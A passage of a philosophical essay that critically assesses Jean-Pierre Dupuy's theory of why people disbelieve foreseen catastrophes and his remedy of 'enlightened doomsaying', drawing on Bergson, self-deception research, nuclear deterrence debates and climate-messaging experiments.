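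Dupuy's claim also depends on who "we" are. He says that the experts knew but did not address the public, for fear of causing a panic. They informed one government after another, in vain, because politicians were mostly ignorant of science and looked only a few years ahead. If that is right, many of those who failed to act did not know about the danger, while the experts who knew about it also believed in it. The claim applies only to people who heard the warning, accepted it and carried on as before.

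### Probable and impossible

The philosopher Henri Bergson described being in something like this state, in a passage that Dupuy quotes. Before the First World War, war with Germany seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible", and this contradictory idea lasted until the day the war broke out. When he learned on 4 August 1914 that Germany had declared war on France, he was horrified, but he also marvelled at how easily something so enormous had passed from the abstract to the concrete.

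Bergson's account is better evidence than the climate record because he describes what he felt, not only what he failed to do. But it is one man's recollection, published eighteen years later, and he had thought war was probable without knowing that it would come. It shows that people can judge an event likely even when it doesn't seem possible to them.

Dupuy explains the feeling with Bergson's view of art, that an artist creates the possibility of a work together with the work. Before Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, nobody could have picked it out from a stock of possible plays. Dupuy extends this to destruction. After 11 September people said that the worst horror had now become possible, as if it had not been possible before. Yet less than a month later the American authorities had to remind their citizens how grave the attacks had been. A catastrophe thus seems impossible before it happens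 and normal soon afterwards. This makes things harder for anyone trying to prevent one, because a disaster that never happens still seems impossible and the effort looks wasted. Many people concluded that programmers had wasted their effort in repairing computers before the year 2000.

Dupuy takes another case from Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Levi asked why many European Jews refused to believe in industrial extermination, even on the railway platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau, and he quoted an old German adage that things that are not morally possible cannot exist. People do reason this way, from "this would be monstrous" to "this is not happening". But the Nazis had worked hard to deceive their victims about where the trains were going, so many of them never had the knowledge that Dupuy says people fail to believe, and by the time they reached the platform it was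 too late to act on it. The killing was also already under way, so Dupuy's own explanation, that people regard the future as unreal, does not explain their disbelief.

### Freedom and the unreal future

Dupuy gives this explanation briefly in the 2005 paper. With one premise that he leaves unstated, the fourth, it runs as follows:

1. We believe that we have free will, so people might always act otherwise.
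2. We infer that statements about future free acts, such as "John will pay back his debt tomorrow", are neither true nor false, and hence that the future is not real.
3. What is not real cannot be known, and there is nothing in it to fear or to hope for.
4. The catastrophes in question depend on what people will freely do.
5. Therefore we do not believe in them, even when we know that they are about to happen.

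Dupuy accepts that we are free, but he calls it "a sheer logical fallacy" to infer from this that the future is not real. He thinks we can be free even if the future is fixed, much as his Calvinist chooses freely although God has settled his fate. So we can know about the disaster, but a mistaken theory of time keeps us from believing in it.

The same theory implies that we should also fail to believe in many other future events that we do take seriously. John's creditor may worry about tomorrow because John is free not to pay. People save for old age and dread operations, though both depend on what others will freely do. Someone who thinks that nothing has yet settled whether there will be a war can also think it 90 percent likely and be terrified. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, report Dupuy's view that a catastrophe must appear inevitable if people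 are to take it seriously. But householders take fires seriously enough to insure against them, even though the fires will probably never happen.

Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, gives a more plausible version of the argument. People picture time as branching, and because some branches avoid the catastrophe, they do not think drastic action is absolutely urgent. Many people seem to take this attitude to the climate. But their mistake would then be that they are too hopeful about which branch they are on, and a better estimate of the odds could correct it without a new theory of time.

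Dupuy and Grinbaum add an explanation specific to catastrophes, which is that such events are singular, so nobody has any experience from which to judge them. They compare this with a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, in which you choose one of two urns and bet on the colour of a ball drawn from it. Each urn holds twenty balls. The first has ten red and ten black, while the second has red and black in unknown proportions. Whatever you suppose about the second urn, one of the colours must seem at least as likely as not, so betting on that colour should be at least as good as betting on the first urn. Ellsberg found that even leading economists tended to prefer the first. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that people avoid acting where they lack information, and do nothing if they are allowed to.

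This makes the obstacle look rather like uncertainty again, which Dupuy had dismissed as an alibi. The joint paper is also more cautious than his own essays. It describes disbelief as an obstacle at least as important as uncertainty, and concedes that people sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust.

In some cases disbelief may even be reasonable. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), Dupuy considers a slow catastrophe that ends in sudden collapse, where the closer people come to the collapse, the more objective reason they have to think it far off. A rule of Laplace's illustrates how this could happen. If all you know about a system is that it has survived for n years, the rule puts the chance that it will fail in the next year at 1/(n + 2). That is one in ten after 8 years and one in a hundred after 98, so you are most confident just before the end. Your disbelief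 then comes from misleading evidence, not from a failure to believe what you know.

### Where self-deception might come in

People who ignore a coming catastrophe because they hold a mistaken theory of time or lack experience are not deceiving themselves, since neither explanation gives them a motive. Dupuy comes closer to describing self-deception when he cites the "inverse principle of risk evaluation", which the English researcher David Fleming proposed in 1996. It holds that a community tends to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. Dupuy adds that questioning what we have learned to regard as progress would have such enormous repercussions that we do not believe the catastrophe lies ahead.

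This gives people a motive for disbelief, and it fits Mele's account of self-deception, on which a motive biases how someone handles the evidence. Similarly, the women in Kunda's caffeine study doubted the warning when it threatened them badly. Motivated denial also explains, as the argument about time does not, why Democrats and Republicans in the United States have long disagreed about how serious global warming is. They presumably share the same conception of time, but they differ in what they would have to give up, or admit, if the warnings were right.

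Dupuy does not draw this connection. He mentions Fleming's principle and then moves from psychology to the metaphysics of time. In 2005 he cites the 1998 volume on self-deception, along with his papers on Newcomb's problem and on common knowledge, to support the claim that freedom does not make the future unreal. Dupuy and Grinbaum cite it for "projected time", Dupuy's alternative picture in which the future is fixed. The link he does make is therefore based on the Calvinists, not on Davidson's balding man.

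Readers can reconstruct other links. Esquirol's patients, who accepted that they were ill but lacked conviction, resemble Bergson before the war. This resemblance helps describe the condition but does not explain why healthy people would be in it. Dupuy's account of gifts suggests how people might fail to act even though nobody disbelieves anything. If everyone knows about a danger but it is not common knowledge, each person can go on as if the others had not noticed, and those who would act only with others have no signal to begin.

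A large survey, which Dupuy does not use as evidence, suggests that people underestimate how willing others are to act on climate change. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Peter Andre and colleagues drew on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 89 per cent wanted their government to do more, and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that 43 per cent of their compatriots would give this much.

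Unlike Dupuy's villagers, many of the respondents have a false belief about the others, but the practical effect may be similar. A woman who would pay if most people did will keep her money if she wrongly thinks that they won't, even if she fully believes the climate warnings. The figures may overstate willingness to pay, since respondents could say they would pay without having to do so, and those who guessed low may have allowed for this. But if most people want their governments to do more, general disbelief does not obviously explain why governments do so little.

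### People who believe and still do nothing

Even perfect knowledge of one another's beliefs might not be enough, because each person may do better by leaving the work to others. Suppose 1,000 people can each cut their emissions at a cost of 100, and each cut prevents 200 of damage, spread evenly among them. Someone who makes the cut pays 100 and gets back 0.2. If everyone makes it, each gets back 200 and is 100 better off than if nobody had. Yet whatever the others do, each person is 99.8 better off refusing. Refusing is therefore a dominant strategy, even for someone entirely convinced that the disaster is coming.

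Some of Dupuy's examples fit this pattern better than disbelief. Discussing the Kyoto protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, Dupuy says that the Americans have no intention of giving up their way of life, which they identify with freedom. European governments, he says, promise to respect the treaty but avoid telling their citizens that it is a tiny first step. On this description, the Americans are protecting something they value and the European governments are hiding a truth from other people, and neither has to doubt that the climate is warming.

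Looking at choices that benefit only the person making them would help to distinguish these explanations. A free-rider who believes that seas are rising will not pay to stop them, but he will avoid buying a house on the beach, whereas someone who doesn't really believe it may buy one. Dupuy's evidence is nearly all about collective action, where believers and disbelievers can behave the same way.

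Powerful interests are a further difficulty for Dupuy's diagnosis. Shores points out that those who profit from fossil fuels seem intent on keeping their short-term gains, and may plan to use them to shelter from the consequences. Shores retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men invited to talk about the future of technology. One of them was building an underground bunker, and the group spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after a collapse, when money would be worthless. These men seem to have believed the warnings enough to plan around them, so persuading them that the future is real would not give them a reason to prevent a disaster they expect to survive.

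## Does Dupuy's remedy ask people to deceive themselves?

Dupuy's remedy, enlightened doomsaying, is to avert a future catastrophe by treating it as real, as if one were already looking back on it. He often introduces it with a parable by Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German philosopher who wrote about the catastrophes of the twentieth century.

As Dupuy retells it, Noah has grown tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife may do. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He answers that many people have, and that they are among them. They ask when it happened, and he says, "Tomorrow." He explains that by the day after tomorrow the flood will have happened and nobody will be left to mourn, so he is mourning tomorrow's dead today. Then he goes home, takes off the sackcloth, washes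 his face and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false". Later a roofer joins them.

Dupuy thinks every prophet of doom faces the same paradox as Noah. People find a catastrophe credible only if they take it to be part of a fixed future, but then they have no reason to resist it. In Noah's case, the carpenter is wasting his time if the deaths are certain, but if his work can prevent them, Noah should not have spoken of them as though they had happened.

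Ordinary warnings avoid the difficulty. Dupuy, in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), gives the example of Bison futé, a French service that forecasts traffic jams. It announces what will happen if drivers keep to their plans, so it is not wrong if they change their plans and the roads stay clear. Noah could likewise have warned that everyone would drown unless somebody built an ark. Dupuy thinks such warnings are too weak, and he blames the view of time behind them.

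### Branching time and projected time

In branching time, the past is fixed and the future divides into many paths. We prevent a disaster by taking a path that avoids it, and it will always be true that the disaster could have happened. Dupuy objects in *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023) that if a catastrophe is merely possible, it is equally possible that it will not happen, so we will not be motivated enough to delay it. This does not follow, because two outcomes can both be possible without being equally likely.

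Projected time, his alternative, works as follows:

1. People treat the future as fixed. Whatever they imagine doing now, they hold that future constant.
2. Since there is only one future, an event that never happens was never possible. Prevention in the ordinary sense therefore makes no sense, because there is no unrealised disaster to have prevented.
3. The past depends counterfactually on what comes later. If people were going to act differently, the prediction they heard would have been different.
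4. What people do still causes the future. They hear the prediction and react to it, and their reactions help to produce the outcome.
5. So a prediction comes true only if people's reactions to it bring about what it foretold. Dupuy calls such a future a fixed point. Past and future then form a loop, in which each determines the other.

The third step comes from Dupuy's analysis of the Calvinists, who could have idled, but for whom God's decree would then have been different. In projected time, the prediction replaces the decree. Dupuy draws this link himself in *mad made world*, an essay that the editors of the journal *Inference* adapted from his French. It goes from Noah's flood to Plantinga's counterfactual power over the past, and then applies that power to nuclear strategy. The idea fits prophets better than Calvinists, because God did not base his decree on how hard people would work,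 but a competent prophet does base his announcement on how he expects people to react. The being in Newcomb's problem similarly bases its guess on what the chooser will do.

Dupuy's example of a loop that closes is French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners wanted an image of the future attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to act to bring it about. Suppose that when planners announce growth of x per cent, firms invest enough to produce actual growth of 1 + 0.75x per cent. If the planners announce 8 per cent, growth is 7 per cent, but if they announce 4 per cent, growth is also 4 per cent, so 4 is the fixed point where the announcement matches the result.

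A catastrophe that people can avert has no such point, because whatever the prophet predicts, people's response makes the prediction false. If he predicts the catastrophe, they prevent it, and if he predicts safety, they relax and the catastrophe happens.

### A catastrophe that happens by accident

Dupuy answers by adding "barring an accident" to the prediction. The image of the future should be repulsive and credible enough to make people block it, unless an accident occurs. He gives the accident a very small probability, ε, and claims that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* it fails with probability ε. In branching time this is trivial, since a method that fails once in a hundred times works the other ninety-nine. In projected time he means that if ε were zero, the future would not contain the catastrophe at all, and people would not have the fear that makes them prevent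 it.

Dupuy holds that there is one future rather than two branches, and that it includes both the disaster and its absence, as a quantum system can be in a superposition of two states. He calls this indeterminacy, to distinguish it from ignorance of what will happen. By 2020 he had become more cautious about the physics and said that a strict analogy with quantum mechanics would raise too many problems. He also said that this indeterminacy has no probability, because probabilities presuppose alternatives and a necessary future has none. Yet he still wanted the catastrophe to have as small a "weight" as possible, and it is hard to see what this weight could be if not a probability.

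Dupuy models his remedy on nuclear deterrence. Under mutually assured destruction, each side threatens a retaliation that would destroy both. But a country that has already suffered an attack would gain nothing by retaliating, so its enemy may not believe the threat. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that criminal punishment deters partly because it sometimes fails to, which lets everyone see offenders being punished. Nuclear deterrence can't rely on such examples, because even one failure would be catastrophic.

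Some strategists and philosophers, including Bernard Brodie and David Lewis, replied that nobody needs to make a threat, because the weapons deter by existing, just as people keep away from a tiger without asking what it intends. Dupuy argues that this "existential deterrence" can be rational only if future events happen necessarily. He accepts that threatening to kill a billion people would then be no different from killing them, and concludes that deterrence is a moral abomination even if it works.

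Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, thought luck had prevented nuclear war. Dupuy suggests that the Cold War's many near misses may have protected us by keeping people afraid. He compares them to his own shock when an Air France flight from Rio to Paris disappeared into the sea the day after his daughter had taken the same route. He doubts he would have felt the same if she had flown a year earlier. This describes well how a disaster that did not happen can affect someone, but branching time easily explains it, because she nearly chose the other day. And if near misses count in favour of deterrence, it is hard to say what short of a war could count against it.

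A forecaster can also account for how people will respond to her forecast without treating the catastrophe as fixed. Suppose that disaster is certain if nobody expects it, and that each percentage point of risk she announces leads people to take precautions that cut the real risk by nine points. If she announces 5 per cent, the real risk is 55 per cent. If she announces 10, it is 10, so she can truthfully say, "The risk is 10 per cent, allowing for what you will do when you hear this." Her forecast lacks only the feeling that the victims are already dead, which Noah created with sackcloth and ashes.

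### Adopting a belief for its effects

Dupuy requires a metaphysics of time to be consistent and useful for the problem at hand, but he does not require it to be true. He appeals to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that we might choose a non-Euclidean geometry because it is more convenient, not because it is truer.

Dupuy's remedy invites the charge of self-deception. Suppose I try to believe that a catastrophe will happen because believing it would make me act. That reason is not evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and if I expect my plan to work, I have good reason to think it won't. The plan also seems likely to fail because I know that I am tricking myself, which is the problem Mele raised in his dynamic paradox. Similarly, setting a watch ten minutes fast works only while the wearer forgets about it.

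Dupuy admits that the lone prophet uses a ruse. The prophet pretends to read a message from the future, but he has adjusted it to his listeners' reactions, and the ruse works better if they don't know this. That is ordinary deception, though for a good purpose. Dupuy also describes a more democratic version, in which a group acts as its own prophet, as the French planners did on the country's behalf. Nobody is deceived in this version, because everyone knows that the future depends on what they do and accepts treating it as a fixed landmark as a convention.

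The convention does not require self-deception, but it may not solve Dupuy's original problem, which was that people know about the catastrophe and do not believe in it. A group that agrees to act as if the catastrophe were coming must already be willing to act.

Dupuy's defence of the Calvinists suggests a better reply, though he does not give it. The carpenter can believe both that the future is fixed and that he is free not to build, because if he were not going to build, the past would have been different, including what Noah foretold. These two beliefs are consistent, like the Calvinist's beliefs in election and free choice, so the carpenter need not hide either from himself.

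This reply shows that someone can believe in a fixed future and still have work to do, but not that he can believe in a catastrophe while working to avert it. The Calvinist believes he is saved and lives accordingly. To resemble the carpenter, he would have to believe he was damned and work hard so that this might become false. He also accepts predestination because he thinks it is true. If he had accepted it because it makes people work harder, we would more readily suspect him of deceiving himself.

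Dupuy answers the first difficulty with a technical claim that the truth of a statement about what must happen depends on when someone makes it. "The catastrophe will necessarily have happened" can be true today and become false once the date passes safely, so the carpenter would believe nothing false while building. But if a friend says on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, and Tuesday is dry, we think she was already wrong on Monday. And someone who hopes and expects to be wrong in this way hardly believes the forecast.

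Believing that the future is fixed is not self-deception. Many philosophers believe it for independent reasons, and someone who adopts the belief for convenience goes beyond her evidence but does not contradict it. Making oneself believe that a catastrophe will happen in order to prevent it would be self-deception, if anyone could manage it. Dupuy's formula with the accident avoids this because it announces that the catastrophe will be averted. He wrote in 2020 that the misfortune should appear only as a watermark in an announcement of good fortune, much as a court publishes a minority opinion along with its judgment. A person can sincerely believe such an announcement because it gives up the certainty that was supposed to make the catastrophe credible. But the announcement is then close to what the careful forecaster would have told her, and Dupuy does not explain why it should move her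 more.

### The quarrel over collapse

The problem of certainty came up again when Dupuy attacked the French "collapsologists", who study what they expect to be the collapse of industrial civilisation. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens popularised the idea in a 2015 book. Yves Cochet wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain around 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now change its course only slightly. Dupuy objects that such announcements spread panic and discourage people from acting, which makes collapse more likely. He also accuses these writers of confusing certainty, which concerns our knowledge, with necessity, which concerns the events themselves. They attribute to him the view that we have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if we regard it as certain, a view he calls absurd.

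They had some excuse, since the subtitle of his 2002 book means "When the impossible is certain". Declerck and Macraigne conclude that the quarrel rests largely on a misunderstanding and that both sides are responsible for it. They look for an alternative in the work of Gaston Berger, a French pioneer of foresight studies, who distinguished events from situations. This distinction could help, because if collapse is a situation people are gradually entering, nobody has to treat one future event as fixed.

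Dupuy is right that necessity and certainty differ. An unproved theorem may be necessarily true without anyone being certain of it. But a prophet who tells people that a disaster must happen is also telling them that it will. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow said that nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically reduced their arsenals. Dupuy says that Snow should have written "necessity". The decade passed without such a reduction or a nuclear war, so Snow would have been wrong with either word.

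The quarrel also exposes a tension in Dupuy's argument. In 2005 he said that a catastrophe could not be the fixed point, because people who foresaw it would stop it. In 2020 he said that prophesying an imminent catastrophe helps to bring it about. If people respond to the prophecy by giving up, the catastrophe is a valid fixed point. A theory of time cannot establish whether they will act or give up, because that is a question about human behaviour.

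Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear politics, raises a similar worry. Dupuy concedes that enlightened doomsaying is not a blueprint for political action, and Pelopidas thinks that people who see how hard it is to put into practice may just hope for good luck. His worry gains support from an observation Dupuy takes from the financier Peter Thiel, that investors have no interest in the thought that capitalism might end, because if it did, nothing else would matter.

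A possible reply, from Defilippi (2021) in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, is that the Doomsday Clock is a working example of enlightened doomsaying. The clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947, shows how close humanity is to destroying itself. But its hands move backwards as well as forwards, so it is more like a traffic forecast than Noah's mourning, and its fame does not show that it has changed what governments do. The French planners had the backing of a state and were promising growth, from which most firms could expect to profit. A plan to avoid climate catastrophe imposes costs, and those who expect to escape the consequences have little reason to join in.

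Childs is much more favourable and thinks that Dupuy's model could end the inaction over climate change, but offers no evidence that it has done so. Childs's only criticism is that Dupuy does not distinguish clearly enough between natural catastrophes, those that people cause, and those that are partly both. This matters more than Childs suggests, because predictions and outcomes form a loop only where people's reactions change the outcome. Noah's ark, for example, saves lives but does not stop the rain. Nuclear war and climate change both depend on what people do, but fear can prevent a nuclear war by making a few leaders hold back, whereas limiting climate change requires a great many people to make sacrifices for decades. So even if Dupuy is right about deterrence, the same kind of fear may not help limit climate change.

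### Testing alarming messages

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared eleven messages and exercises that experts had proposed for encouraging climate action. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. They measured belief in climate change and support for climate policies, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and asked whether participants would share climate information on social media. Participants could also earn up to eight real trees by doing a dull task. For each tree, they searched a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

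Three of the exercises resemble parts of Dupuy's remedy. One used "doom and gloom" to frighten participants about what could happen within a young adult's lifetime. Another asked them to write a letter telling a child, who would read it as an adult in about 2055, what they had done for the planet. The third, which comes closest to looking back from the future, asked them to imagine themselves in 2030 and write to their present selves about what they should have done.

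The gloomy message increased willingness to share information by 12.1 per cent, more than any other message. The letter to the child raised support for climate policies the most, by 2.6 points. The largest rise in belief was 2.3 points, after an exercise that presented climate change as close to home. No message led people to plant more trees than the control group, and the gloomy message and the letter to the child both seemed to reduce planting. Among people who started with low to moderate belief, the gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies.

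The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they had less time or patience left. When the researchers adjusted for this, five other messages increased planting, but none of the three that resemble Dupuy's remedy did. About half the participants planted the maximum of eight trees, which left little room for improvement. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, identified messages that motivated people to act, but feedback on their own carbon footprints did not.

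These experiments do not test projected time. The letter from 2030 left open whether the world would still be able to keep warming below two degrees, so its writers were looking back from one possible future among several. The participants also did the exercises alone, once, in a few minutes, whereas Dupuy wants a whole society to share an image of the future. He could also say that agreeing with a statement such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity" shows only what people know, not what they believe in his sense.

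The results are still evidence against the hope that describing a disaster more vividly will by itself lead people to make sacrifices. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, and frightening people made them more willing to share information but not to do more tedious work. To test Dupuy's own proposal, researchers would have to tell one group that a disaster will happen unless people act, and another that it will have happened, barring an accident that saves or dooms them. They would then compare how much each group gives up to prevent it.
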